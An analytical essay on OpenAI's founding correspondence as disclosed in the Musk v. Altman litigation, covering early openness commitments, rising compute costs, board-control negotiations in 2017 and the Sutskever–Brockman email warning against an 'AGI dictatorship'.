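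In March a fact checker from the magazine *Wired* asked Brockman whether it was accurate to say that OpenAI was giving away *all* of its research. Brockman sent his proposed answers to Musk to check that Musk would say the same. He wrote that giving the research away seemed best for now, but that in the longer term "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk replied "Sounds good" six hours later. The full text is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Fact checkers use such answers to correct the magazine's own sentences, so this wasn't quite a public statement, but Brockman was plainly willing for the public to know.

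So the founders didn't hide the condition on openness, but Sutskever was more definite in private. He told his colleagues that it *will* make sense to become less open as AI approaches, while Brockman told *Wired* that it *might* be better not to share something at once. A reader of the public version would picture an open lab that occasionally delays a dangerous result, but Sutskever was describing a whole lab that becomes more secretive as its work becomes more important. OpenAI came closer to saying this publicly in 2018, when it predicted in its Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. Neither Sutskever nor Brockman mentioned recruitment in these public answers on openness.

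Brockman's answer to *Wired* also included a promise that has held up less well than anything he said about open source. He wrote that, whatever happened to the research, OpenAI would be "giving away all the benefits of all of our research", and that it wanted those benefits to go to the world rather than to any one institution. When OpenAI defended itself in March 2024, it pointed to a free version of its product that hundreds of millions of people were using. That is a large benefit, but OpenAI also sold subscriptions and had promised Microsoft a large share of its profits, which is hard to describe as giving away all the benefits.

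### Openness as a recruiting tactic

OpenAI published the openness email to embarrass Musk, but many readers found it more embarrassing for OpenAI. In Big Technology's *After Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz called openness a ploy and concluded that it had been "more of a recruiting tactic than a dedication to open source". Cutting text from its quotation of the email, just before the parenthesis, did not help OpenAI's case.

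The text supports the first half of this. Recruitment is the only reason Sutskever gives for sharing everything in the short term. He doesn't mention that other scientists could find mistakes in the work, or that publishing spreads power. He may have had other reasons, since this was a quick Saturday email about something else. But recruitment was the reason that came to mind when he was writing to people he didn't need to impress.

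"Ploy" is harder to justify, because it suggests that OpenAI tricked its recruits. The people who asked questions on Reddit were the sort OpenAI wanted to hire, and Sutskever and Brockman told them that publishing was the policy "today" and could change. Scientists who joined to publish were able to do so. Someone who had read only Altman's interview with Levy would have better grounds for complaint.

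Donors might have a complaint as well. Ingram argued in *Elon Musk makes a good point* that even if Musk was acting purely out of self-interest, he was right to ask what had happened to the early commitments to openness, which had surely helped OpenAI raise money. This argument holds for donors in general but is weaker for Musk, who had seen the private version of those commitments.

### What Musk agreed to

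OpenAI published the exchange to show that "Elon understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a blog about AI lawsuits, called "Yup" perhaps the biggest "smoking gun" among Musk's emails. On its own, a one-word reply sent five minutes after a message about something complicated would be weak evidence. But Musk had also agreed in June 2015 to a plan under which some work would stay private. And in March 2016 he approved Brockman's answers after Brockman had asked him, in effect, whether he would say the same to a journalist. That email is better evidence than "Yup", though OpenAI didn't quote it in its post. Musk can hardly have believed that OpenAI would publish everything forever.

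But Musk agreed to secrecy for the sake of safety. Sutskever's argument was about an unscrupulous builder in a hard takeoff, and Brockman's about dangerous technology. Neither said OpenAI might keep its methods secret in order to sell them. If Musk's complaint is that the lab used a safety exception as cover for commerce, his "Yup" doesn't contradict it.

Musk's lawyers made a broader argument at the trial. Steven Molo told the jury that OpenAI was like a museum whose shop had sold the Picassos and locked them away where nobody could see them, with the Picassos standing for AI research. According to The Ringer (2026), he asked the jurors whether OpenAI had a charitable mission to develop safe AI "open-sourced for the good of humanity". In his closing argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, he said that the founding charter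 required OpenAI to open-source its technology. That overstates what the founders wrote. Their certificate said that the corporation would "seek to" do this "when applicable", and by January 2016 Sutskever and Musk had agreed that OpenAI should become less open at a later stage.

OpenAI's lawyers focused on Musk's own company, xAI. Bill Savitt brought up the "Yup" email and asked whether xAI had open-sourced the advanced versions of its Grok models. "No, but it will," Musk said, according to TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. In her closing argument, Sarah Eddy asked the jurors why, if Musk believed that AGI needed a nonprofit open-source company, he hadn't set one up when he started a competitor. His choices at xAI make him look inconsistent, but he founded it seven years after the email, so they are only weak evidence of what he thought he was agreeing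 to in 2016.

### Safety and self-interest on the same timetable

On a kinder reading of the email, the founders heard a serious safety argument three weeks after the launch and accepted it. Sutskever stated the argument fairly, without getting defensive or attacking Hassabis, and said what he would change. Within days he was discussing the control problem with strangers on Reddit.

Altman had planned since June to withhold some work, so the essay didn't convert him. The new element in January was the expectation that the lab would become steadily less open because a hard takeoff was possible. The founders accepted the argument but did little about it. Alexander had ended by hoping that OpenAI's leaders would "have a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". Altman's proposed rule about the board's consent was the obvious candidate, but nobody in the thread mentions it.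 On Reddit, Sutskever said that OpenAI had a "seed" ethics committee, which consisted of Musk and Altman.

The founders could have used openness to recruit and also believed the safety argument. Sutskever's email gives recruitment as the reason to publish now and safety as the reason to stop later. Alexander had already wondered whether OpenAI was an act of desperation, in which Dr. Good tries a risky strategy to get ahead of careless rivals. He thought that "getting the cooperation of the academic and open-source community" might be the point of it. If so, the founders used openness to recruit people for the sake of safety.

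The two ideas conflict only if early publication is dangerous. In that case the lab was taking a risk with everyone's future to hire better people, and somebody should at least have asked how large the risk was. Sutskever probably thought it was tiny in 2016, and he may have been right about the papers OpenAI was writing at the time.

A cynic can still point out that the timetable was convenient. A new lab with no products gains from publishing because it needs scientists and a reputation, but once it has those and something valuable to protect, it gains from secrecy. A company that cared nothing for safety would open up and close down at about the same times as Sutskever's plan required, so OpenAI's later secrecy doesn't show which motive was at work. Kantrowitz noticed that, because Microsoft's licence stopped at AGI, OpenAI also had an incentive to be close enough to AGI to justify keeping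 its research secret, without ever reaching it.

Two pieces of evidence from 2022 show how hard it is to separate the motives. OpenAI removed the words about open source from its certificate that year. According to KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial, Altman explained that OpenAI didn't want to accelerate its competitors' progress. That explanation fits both Alexander's concern about Dr. Amoral and ordinary commercial rivalry. But in October 2022 Altman wrote to the board, in an email that Willison (2026) quotes, that OpenAI should soon release a model about as capable as GPT-3 for people to run on their own computers. He thought this would help to discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

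You can defend even that on safety grounds if you think fewer competitors make for a safer race, though Altman doesn't say so in the passage. VICE reported that in early 2025 he told Reddit users OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy, though he added that not everyone at the company agreed. His remark suggests he didn't think safety had required all of the secrecy. None of this shows what Sutskever had in mind in January 2016, when OpenAI had no products to protect and he was mostly worried about hiring.

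## June to September 2017: computing costs and the terms of control

By the summer of 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind about what was holding AI back. In February 2016 he had told Musk that the field lacked ideas and that big clusters of computers mattered less. On 12 June 2017, in the first of a planned series of fortnightly updates, he wrote that 95 percent of progress came from "the ability to run big experiments quickly".

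In the update, which Habryka reproduces in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sutskever explained that until recently nobody could spread a single experiment over many machines. Google's extra computers had only let it run more experiments at once, so a university could keep up. Then several groups learned to combine hundreds of GPUs, the graphics chips that do most of the arithmetic in training neural networks, and run an experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

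His example was Dota 2, a video game that professional teams play. OpenAI's program for the simplified one-on-one version already used more than a thousand processor cores in every experiment, and the full five-on-five game would need experiments at least ten times larger. He asked for ten times as many GPUs within a month or two. Musk replied the next morning that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint". In an April court filing, OpenAI (2025) traced its need for investors to this project. It said that a general learning method had kept improving with more computing power, "seemingly without limit".

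### Ten billion dollars

In a 12 July email with the subject line "The business of building AGI", Sutskever argued that the speed of the available computers limits what researchers can discover, just as physicists with too small a particle accelerator will learn little however clever they are. Neural networks were among the earliest ideas in AI, he wrote, and had been right all along but had needed modern hardware. Breakthroughs tended to come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, had around 100,000 GPUs, compared with OpenAI's 600.

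He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. After that, spending would have to rise exponentially, though he thought AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

A charity could have afforded the 5,000 GPUs, which would have cost about half of the $35 million a year that Musk, Altman and the other donors had planned to give. But the $10 billion that the hardware alone might cost was ten times the commitment that the founders had announced at the launch. It was also about 75 times what the nonprofit raised from 2016 to 2020. In its October 2025 motion, OpenAI (2025) put its charitable contributions for those years at about $133.2 million.

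OpenAI wrote in March 2024 that the founders had realised in early 2017 that they would need "billions of dollars per year". The released emails from that summer are more modest, giving a total for hardware but no yearly figure in the billions. The founders may have estimated larger costs elsewhere, but the immediate request was for $12 million. They began planning a company because of what they expected to need later.

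If Sutskever was right about the cost, only a few rich organisations could build AGI, so it mattered more who ran them. The cost also made it harder to spread power widely, as the founders had first hoped, because whoever paid for the computers would be well placed to set the terms.

Sutskever expected deep-learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. He wrote that in as little as four years, each overnight experiment would use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He thought finding that algorithm would take another two to four years. This scenario is close to a hard takeoff, but he doesn't say what the lab should do if it happens. He lists what OpenAI needs to build "safe AGI", but the items are better results, more GPUs, more staff and "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

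The closest thing to safety work in the email is a progress note on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an AI system. Sutskever expected to solve the problem completely by the end of August. Eight days later, he reported that OpenAI had released a new adversarial example that fooled a camera from every angle. He also asked for a decisive lead without saying how the lab would use it. However, OpenAI blacked out the lines after the first note, so he may have written more about safety than readers can see, and an email asking for money is an unlikely place for a safety plan.

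### From a chip deal to a company

The "overwhelming hardware advantage" was to come partly from exclusive access to the designs of Cerebras, a start-up that was developing AI chips. Brockman met Musk on 13 July and texted Zilis about it that evening. He said they had discussed a "reverse merger" with Cerebras, which had "turned into talking about structure". Musk had said that a nonprofit was definitely right early on but might not be right now, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. The merger may have raised the question of structure because a charity has no shares with which to buy a company. Musk was still seeking donations, and was about to ask somebody for one at Sun Valley, where executives gather every summer.

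On 20 July Sutskever reported that a simulated robot hand could solve a Rubik's cube, then listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among upcoming items. He had first asked for more GPUs less than six weeks earlier.

The next day Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a *New York Times* article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman agreed entirely and set out a path in three stages:

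1. A nonprofit doing AI research, until the end of 2017.
2. A for-profit company doing research and hardware, from 2018.
3. A government project, with the date given as "when: ??".

In the commentary in its December 2024 post, OpenAI mentions only the second stage, though it prints the whole email underneath. The third stage is a surprising proposal from the founders of a private lab. In some ways it addresses Musk's worry about China better than a for-profit would, because a government might make research harder to steal and shareholders wouldn't. The third stage could also have brought in the public authority that critics found missing from Altman's first emails. Musk replied only that he had "a tentative game plan" to discuss at the weekend, and the negotiation that followed was about the company.

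On 11 August OpenAI's program beat one of the world's best players at one-on-one Dota. That night Musk wrote, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event."

### Zilis's seven questions

A meeting that August began in a good mood. Musk had given Teslas to some staff, and Sutskever had painted a picture of one as a present for him. According to Brockman's testimony, reported in Cyprus Mail's *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonise Mars* (2026), Musk became angry when the discussion turned to shares. He said that his business experience entitled him to a majority stake, that he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars, and that he would decide when to give up full control.

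Brockman and Sutskever talked to Zilis over the last weekend of August, and she sent Musk a summary just after midnight on 28 August. She listed seven unanswered questions and said that she was passing on what she had heard without advocating any of it. Brockman and Sutskever wanted to know how much time Musk would spend on the company, and were happy for him to have more control if he spent more time, but not if he spent less. Brockman still leaned toward equal shares for everyone, and Zilis had told him she disagreed. He and Sutskever hoped to raise much more than $100 million at the start, because they thought a data centre alone would cost that much.

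The only demand that seemed non-negotiable to her was an "ironclad agreement to not have any one person have absolute control of AGI". After the first two or three years, the company would have to share out power, whatever happened to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman.

Zilis thought they would accept Musk having "near full control" during that period in return for five to ten hours a week of his time, with some way to overrule him in extreme cases. This was a big concession, and it was safe only if AGI did not arrive before the period ended. In July, Sutskever had estimated that the earliest real chance of AGI was four years away. That left a margin of a year or two, but nobody could make such a forecast with much confidence.

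Musk replied seven minutes later. "This is very annoying," he wrote. "Please encourage them to go start a company. I've had enough." He didn't say which of the seven questions annoyed him, so we can't assume it was the one about AGI.

The talks continued. In text messages of 4 September, Zilis wrote that, as she understood the latest proposal, Musk would always have three board seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was more. Brockman then told her that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60". OpenAI's post attributes this message to Zilis, but it reads as Brockman's answer to her, and Habryka's page attributes it to him. Whoever wrote it, the message is a secondhand report of what Musk wanted. Zilis asked what purpose a majority of the shares would serve if the board held all the power. Brockman's reply suggests that it would matter later, if the company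 moved to a traditional board, which shareholders elect.

### The board proposal

Musk gave his own terms in an email to Sutskever at 12:40 a.m. on 13 September. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three board seats, formally elected by the owners of common stock. Investors in the first round, in which Musk would have a large majority, could appoint four directors, "not three". Musk would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted the board to grow to twelve directors, or about sixteen "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". New investors would probably bring directors, and there would also be independent directors.

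His share of the votes would fall as the board grew:

| Directors | Musk's four seats | The other founders' three | Newcomers | Votes needed to add a director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 43% | 0 | 6 |
| 12 | 33% | 25% | 5 | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | 19% | 9 | 15 |

The change from three seats to four matters most in the first row. Under the version Zilis had described, Musk would have had three votes on a board of seven, one short of a majority. On a board of sixteen, he would have had four votes under either version.

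The proposal also required all but one of the existing directors to agree before anyone could join or leave the board, so any two directors could block a change. On a board of seven, two of Musk's four appointees could preserve his majority by keeping an eighth person out. Two of the other founders could block a newcomer too, but that would only preserve the majority they wanted to end. The dilution that Musk promised therefore depended on his consent. Even on a board of sixteen, where he could no longer win a vote alone, he could have vetoed every appointment and removal.

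Musk set out the rule in a rough email, writing that he was "super tired" and didn't want to overcomplicate things. Lawyers might have fixed it quickly. He may have meant that a new investor would get a seat automatically and that the directors would vote only on who filled it. Even then, two directors could reject every candidate.

Other parts of the plan count in his favour. A single new director would have cut him to half the votes, and a second would have put him in the minority. The company was going to need far more money than he had been giving, and people who invest that much usually want a board seat. He also wrote that if everyone else they had invited onto the board was against them, "we should probably lose". In his experience, boards of good, smart people were reasonable and almost never had a serious battle decided by one vote, so he expected the split of votes not to matter.

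That is probably true of most companies. But a rule about control exists for the rare occasion when people stop being reasonable, and Musk himself thought this board might decide the fate of the world. If the new company had kept Altman's 2015 rule about releasing dangerous technology, Musk's four appointees to the seven-member board could have given the board's consent by themselves.

His proposal also failed to meet the one absolute demand in Zilis's notes. Brockman and Sutskever had wanted a guaranteed date for the end of Musk's control, but he said only that he expected it to be temporary. Altman testified that Musk refused to sign a contract making it so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman also recalled that the others asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, and that Musk said maybe he should pass it to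 his children. Altman was defending himself in court, but the question was a good one because the plan attached four seats to a block of shares, which heirs could inherit.

Musk ended his email by saying he had "a really good feeling about this". Two days later his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered the new company. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent the control email, in which they objected to the whole arrangement, and the talks collapsed.

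### Two versions of the same weeks

OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that all of the founders had agreed on a for-profit, that Musk then demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive, and that the others refused for the sake of the mission. It admits that they "came close to accepting". Its commentary quotes Musk's words about unequivocal initial control but stops before "this will change quickly", which appears only in the full email below the commentary. The court filing of April 2025 cuts the sentence at the same place, though it describes him as demanding sole control "at least in the short term".

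At the trial in April 2026, Musk said that initial control "would make sense" for someone who was providing almost all the money, and that he would have lost it as other investors came in. Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* (2026) reported that he called the talks "brainstorming". *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026) adds that he compared the plan to Tesla, where he began with a majority and now owns about 15 percent. The comparison supports his point about ownership more than his point about control, because he kept running Tesla as his stake shrank.

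Press accounts differ on the share of seats Musk sought. Ortutay reported four out of seven, a majority, while Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported four out of twelve, a third. Both figures are accurate.

Musk also told the jury that his co-founders had gone back on their agreement and wanted to own as much of the company as possible. Zilis's notes give this only limited support. Brockman first asked for equal shares, but Zilis thought he and Sutskever would each settle for a little more than a tenth of Musk's stake, which would be 5 or 6 percent of the company if Musk had 50 to 60. Altman testified that he was frustrated on their behalf because Musk's proposals didn't reflect the work they had put in.

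"Brainstorming" is too weak a word for what Musk did, since he had a company registered. The word also fits badly with notes of a September call, which OpenAI published in January 2026. In the notes, Musk says they have to work out how to "transition from non-profit" to something "essentially philanthropic" that is a B-corp or a C-corp. (A B-corp here means a company legally committed to some public benefit as well as to its shareholders.) He wants it to happen "as quickly as possible". His lawyers had quoted the philanthropic part of the sentence about the transition but left out the change of form.

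Musk objected at the trial that a for-profit may help a nonprofit but "can't become the main thing". In the call notes, though, the new company is plainly meant to be the main thing. Musk says there only that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form", and Sutskever has no opinion about keeping it as long as the main entity is philanthropic at heart.

OpenAI reads too much into the same notes when it says that Musk agreed to the exact structure it has today. Its nonprofit now controls the company, at least on paper, but nobody on the call proposed that. Sutskever instead suggested a new company that would itself be "beholden to the mission", because he worried that an ordinary corporation wouldn't be.

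### Four founders ready to move on

Journalists mostly used this material against Musk. After OpenAI's first release, Gizmodo wrote that he had once supported making the lab more profitable and less open, and that the key difference now was that he was no longer in charge. Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk’s emails* treated the December post as further evidence of this. The criticism is fair. Musk could consistently object to how OpenAI later became a for-profit, but not to the idea of it becoming one.

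The evidence is awkward for the other three as well. Brockman and Sutskever had agreed by 13 July that the nonprofit might no longer be right. Few of Altman's messages from these weeks are public, but Musk says in the call notes that he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman brought it up. In January 2016, when Sutskever wrote that the lab would share less of its science, its nonprofit status was one of the main reasons to trust it anyway. Within twenty months, all four founders were ready to give up the pure nonprofit form. They had found a real problem, and Brockman had warned Reddit users that everything except the mission was a tactic, but a donor who had believed the nonprofit form was a principle could still feel misled.

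At least one donor objected at the time. On 22 September, two days after the talks collapsed, Zilis told Musk what Altman had said to her about fundraising. According to Altman, "Holden" had been "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. This was almost certainly Holden Karnofsky, whose foundation, Open Philanthropy, was a leading funder of research on the risks of AI. Altman mentioned $100 million, though Karnofsky hadn't made a firm commitment. Brockman and Sutskever now believed that a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions in donations. That was far less than $10 billion, but many times the cost of the 5,000 GPUs.

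## September 2017: the email about an AGI dictatorship

By 19 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman were ready to make their final commitment to the new company. They then decided this was a mistake, and at 2:08 the next afternoon Sutskever sent Musk and Altman the control email for them both. They wrote that they had kept several important concerns to themselves because they were afraid of harming the relationship or losing the two men as partners. They asked all four founders to meet that day. They thought that if OpenAI succeeded, this would turn out to have been "the highest stakes conversation the world has seen".

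### What they told Musk

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces an email in which Sutskever and Brockman tell Musk they are happy to give up their shares and make themselves "easily firable" if that lets them work with him. But they say they have been careless about what control of the company would mean for the world, and that the planned structure gives him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

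Musk had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI. Without accusing him of lying, they gave more weight to how he had negotiated. He said he hated being a chief executive, yet he insisted on the post so that everyone would know he was in charge. They feared that as the company got closer to AGI he would choose to keep his control, "despite current intent to the contrary".

Musk had also tried to reassure them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI it would be "much more important than any individual". They don't explain this further, but the likely reason is that the lab would no longer have to listen to its scientists once a machine could do their work. Their threat to leave would be weakest when they needed it most, so they had to settle who would control the company while Musk still needed their agreement.

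They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create one. They therefore concluded that it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to, especially when they could create a structure that avoided the possibility.

I think the best feature of this argument is that nobody has to be a villain for it to work. -- 

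Sutskever and Brockman were only asking Musk to hold himself to the standard he applied to Hassabis. He had already accepted that standard in general in April 2016, when he responded to a question from the *New York Times* columnist Maureen Dowd by telling an aide that they had created OpenAI to keep the power of AI from ending up with a single company or person.

Their evidence about Musk's character is weaker, because many founders want a single leader in the early years without wanting to keep control afterwards. But their argument requires only that he could have kept control, and the board terms he proposed would have allowed that.

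They also raised a smaller worry, that Musk would buy the chip maker Cerebras through Tesla. They thought Tesla's duty to maximize shareholder returns didn't fit OpenAI's mission. This was reasonable, though the company they had been about to join would also have had shareholders.

### What the argument leaves open

Sutskever and Brockman don't say what the other structure would be. The obvious candidate is a board on which no one person has a majority, but it would need a way to choose and remove directors, and a few directors who agreed with one another could still hold unchecked power together. Brockman's July outline had ended with a government project, which might have supplied an outside check, but they don't mention it in the email.

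A board also needs people to obey it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, executives had told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if he didn't return. Six years after the email, the staff still had great power through their ability to leave, but they used it to bring back a chief executive rather than restrain one. This suggests that good voting rules aren't enough if the staff and investors side with the person the board is trying to check. It doesn't refute the prediction, which was about a company closer to AGI than OpenAI was in 2023.

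The email is also entirely about who gives the AGI orders, on the assumption that it will follow them. Scott Alexander had treated getting it to follow orders as the harder problem in his essay. If he was right, even a perfectly designed board could lose control of the AGI.

Sutskever and Brockman knew that refusing to risk a dictatorship might lose them Musk and his money, yet they wrote as though they could avoid one without giving up much. Refusing may also have meant moving more slowly, which mattered if they really believed that Hassabis might build AGI first.

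### What they told Altman

Sutskever and Brockman began their message to Altman by writing that whenever they were stuck, he had an answer that turned out to be "deep and correct". But they hadn't been able to trust his judgements fully during the negotiation, "because we don't understand your cost function". In machine learning, a cost function is the quantity that training tries to minimize, so they meant that they didn't understand what Altman was really trying to achieve.

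They didn't understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation, how it connected to his political goals, and how his thinking had changed over time. They didn't say which political goals they meant.

Both Musk and Altman wanted to be chief executive, and Sutskever and Brockman questioned both of them about it. They were much clearer about what they feared from Musk, whereas Altman puzzled them. In the part addressed to Musk, they call Altman a "genuine counterbalance" to him and say that they had been ready to ignore the long-term question of control "while Sam stood his ground".

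One of the trial exhibits that The Verge describes is consistent with this. In a text message that September, Musk said it was time to create the new company, as he had promised Brockman and Sutskever, and added, "Still no word from Sam Altman btw." Altman may have been holding out on principle or because he wanted the job that Musk was claiming, and the email doesn't show which.

### What they admitted about themselves

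Sutskever and Brockman wrote in the email that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They hadn't pressed Musk on control because they "thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They compared this attitude to that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

The exhibits show that that month, Musk's wealth manager sent him a tidier version of the share table Sutskever and Brockman were proposing. It gave Musk 51.20 percent of the equity and Altman, Sutskever and Brockman 11.01 percent each. The 11.01 percent was about twice what Zilis had thought in August that Sutskever and Brockman would settle for. When Brockman sent Musk a table to approve, Musk replied that they were "pushing too hard". Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Brockman about these weeks at the trial. Local News Matters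 reported that jurors heard about the 11 percent stakes.

The timing makes the admission worse, because they had already identified the danger. On 28 August Zilis had recorded a guarantee against one-person control of AGI as their only non-negotiable demand. They dropped that demand while bargaining over shares, and three weeks later they were ready to commit themselves without it.

Still, the admission is some of the best evidence of sincerity in the correspondence. It made the senders look bad, annoyed Musk, who was funding them, and won them nothing. People who talked about AGI only to get rich would have had no reason to send it. It also shows how easily sincere people can drift. Nearly two years after founding a lab to build AGI, they admitted that they had not been "seriously considering the implications of success", because doing so had seemed hubristic.

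### The replies

Musk answered nine minutes later. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote. "This is the final straw." He told them they could do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" by paying for them to create a start-up. Within the hour he wrote again that this wasn't an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". He didn't mention AGI, dictatorship or the meeting they had asked for.

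A reader of Internal Tech Emails summed up the exchange by calling Altman "obsessed with being CEO", Sutskever "legitimately afraid for the future of our species" and Musk a "petulant jerk". Musk deserves a little more sympathy. He had been negotiating for weeks with two people who now told him they hadn't been speaking their "full truth", and he had reason to wonder whether they would stay. He also gave up the company instead of fighting for control of it, though it's unclear from his reply whether he did so because he couldn't have control.

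Musk's threat about money was less of a change than it sounded. According to The Verge's list, his wealth manager had told him in August that he was holding back the usual quarterly donation of $5 million, and Musk told him to keep holding it. The four were still negotiating then, and the email that Musk called the final straw came some weeks later.

Altman sent a friendly reply the next morning, writing "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", but he answered none of their questions. He never explains in the published emails why he wanted to be chief executive, a position he took in 2019.

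On the morning of 22 September, Zilis wrote to Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue as a nonprofit, and knew they would have to guarantee that they wouldn't leave to do something else. That evening she passed on what Altman had told her. He was happy to keep the nonprofit, but he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, whose messaging he had found inconsistent and at times "childish". He had told them he needed ten days away to work out how far he could trust them and how much he wanted to work with them. It also bothered him that they had kept the whole staff informed, which he thought was a distraction.

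Zilis also reported that Holden Karnofsky was unhappy with the for-profit plan. Transformer adds that Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board at the time and that Open Philanthropy gave the lab $30 million in 2017. Altman was enthusiastic about the nonprofit partly because he hoped that keeping it might bring in a larger donation.

Sutskever and Brockman hoped to resolve their concerns and go on working with Musk, but Musk ended the talks. OpenAI simplified this when it later wrote that "we rejected Elon's terms" for the sake of the mission. That "we" also gives credit to Altman, who was one of the two people Sutskever and Brockman were questioning.

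### A warning about Altman

When the email came out in November 2024, readers knew about Altman's dismissal a year earlier, and many took the email as an early warning. Transformer wrote that Brockman and Sutskever had serious concerns about Altman as early as 2017. A LessWrong commenter thought that, with hindsight, they'd had good reason to worry about his "power-seeking tendencies".

Altman's reaction troubled this commenter more than the questions did. In the commenter's view, two colleagues had raised a difficult and important concern, and Altman had responded as though they had wronged him. The commenter called this gaslighting, and thought it hypocritical of Altman to call them childish and then take ten days off. The criticism is fair if Zilis reported him accurately, but she was summarizing a private conversation for Musk, and the commenter acknowledged that the emails are only snapshots.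 The commenter also suggested that Altman may have called the email childish to side with Musk, who had just dismissed it.

The email looks like a clearer warning about Altman if you leave out its praise for him. Sutskever and Brockman trusted Altman more than themselves to stand up to Musk, and they doubted his judgement and motives without accusing him of dishonesty. Their closest complaint about candor was that his stated reasons kept changing. Sutskever was far blunter by 2023. Fortune (2026) reported his testimony that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

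Sutskever's own dates don't give much support for a link between the two documents. According to Bloomberg, he testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, which dates them to late 2022, five years after the email. In between, he worked under Altman for more than three years. Brockman, who had signed the same questions, stayed close to Altman, and in 2023 Sutskever sent the board a critical memo about Brockman too. The email is good evidence that Altman's closest colleagues found him hard to read in 2017, but not that they foresaw what happened later.

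In 2017 Sutskever thought the founders could design a structure that kept anyone from becoming a dictator. In his deposition eight years later, however, he said that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at power, and that it will be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". He thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for a saint to get the job.

### A quarrel over who would be in charge

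The Verge read the email as a dispute with Musk and Altman essentially on one side and Brockman and Sutskever on the other. That is partly right, because Musk and Altman were the two who wanted the top job. But that also made them rivals, and Altman had resisted Musk when the other two hadn't.

At the trial, both men endorsed the principle in the email. Each said he had wanted no one person to control AGI, and each side accused the other man of seeking that control, SecurityWeek reported. Altman testified that Musk had at first suggested taking 90 percent of the equity and had always wanted a majority, according to Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial*. In an April 2026 post, Altman said he was proud of having resisted Musk's push for one-sided control, The Decoder reported.

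He was entitled to some pride, since Sutskever and Brockman had said much the same about him at the time. But opposing a rival's control is easy and doesn't show that you would accept limits on your own control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a paid expert witness for Musk, criticized all sides more harshly. Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported his view that the "winner-take-all" struggle over AI's future is itself a threat to humanity. On that view, it matters less which founder was sincere, because each could sincerely believe that he had to win to keep someone worse from winning.

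The email can be part of a quarrel and still express a sincere principle. Sutskever and Brockman had just offered to give up their own power, so their email is hard to read as a bid for it. Musk and Altman each wanted the leading role, and neither replied to the email's argument.

### One AGI or many

The founders had started with a different safeguard against dictatorship. In March 2016, Brockman wrote in draft answers for *Wired* that many AIs of about the same ability "could keep any one bad actor in check", though he didn't claim to have all the answers. By September 2017 he and Sutskever were discussing a single AGI in a single company, and how to divide authority over it. The change follows naturally from the rising cost of computers, though nobody remarks on it in the published emails.

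When LessWrong readers argued about the founders' fear of Hassabis, their disagreement was really about the original plan. One reader thought it was too dangerous for many people to have AGI, and that humanity's best chance was a "singleton", a single AI or authority that nobody can challenge, as long as it was in responsible hands. Another replied that the founders had never accepted that a singleton was inevitable.

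Their disagreement depends on both the balance between attack and defense and how hard it is to make an AGI do what its owner wants. If control is easy and defense is strong, many AGIs are safer than one, because no single owner can dominate the rest. If either condition fails, one careless or malicious owner could cause a catastrophe.

A third reader pointed out that letting everybody *use* an AGI isn't the same as letting everybody modify and redeploy it. A lab could give everybody access while guarding the system itself, which reduces the danger from careless owners. But then the guards hold the power, and Sutskever and Brockman's question to Musk was who controls them.

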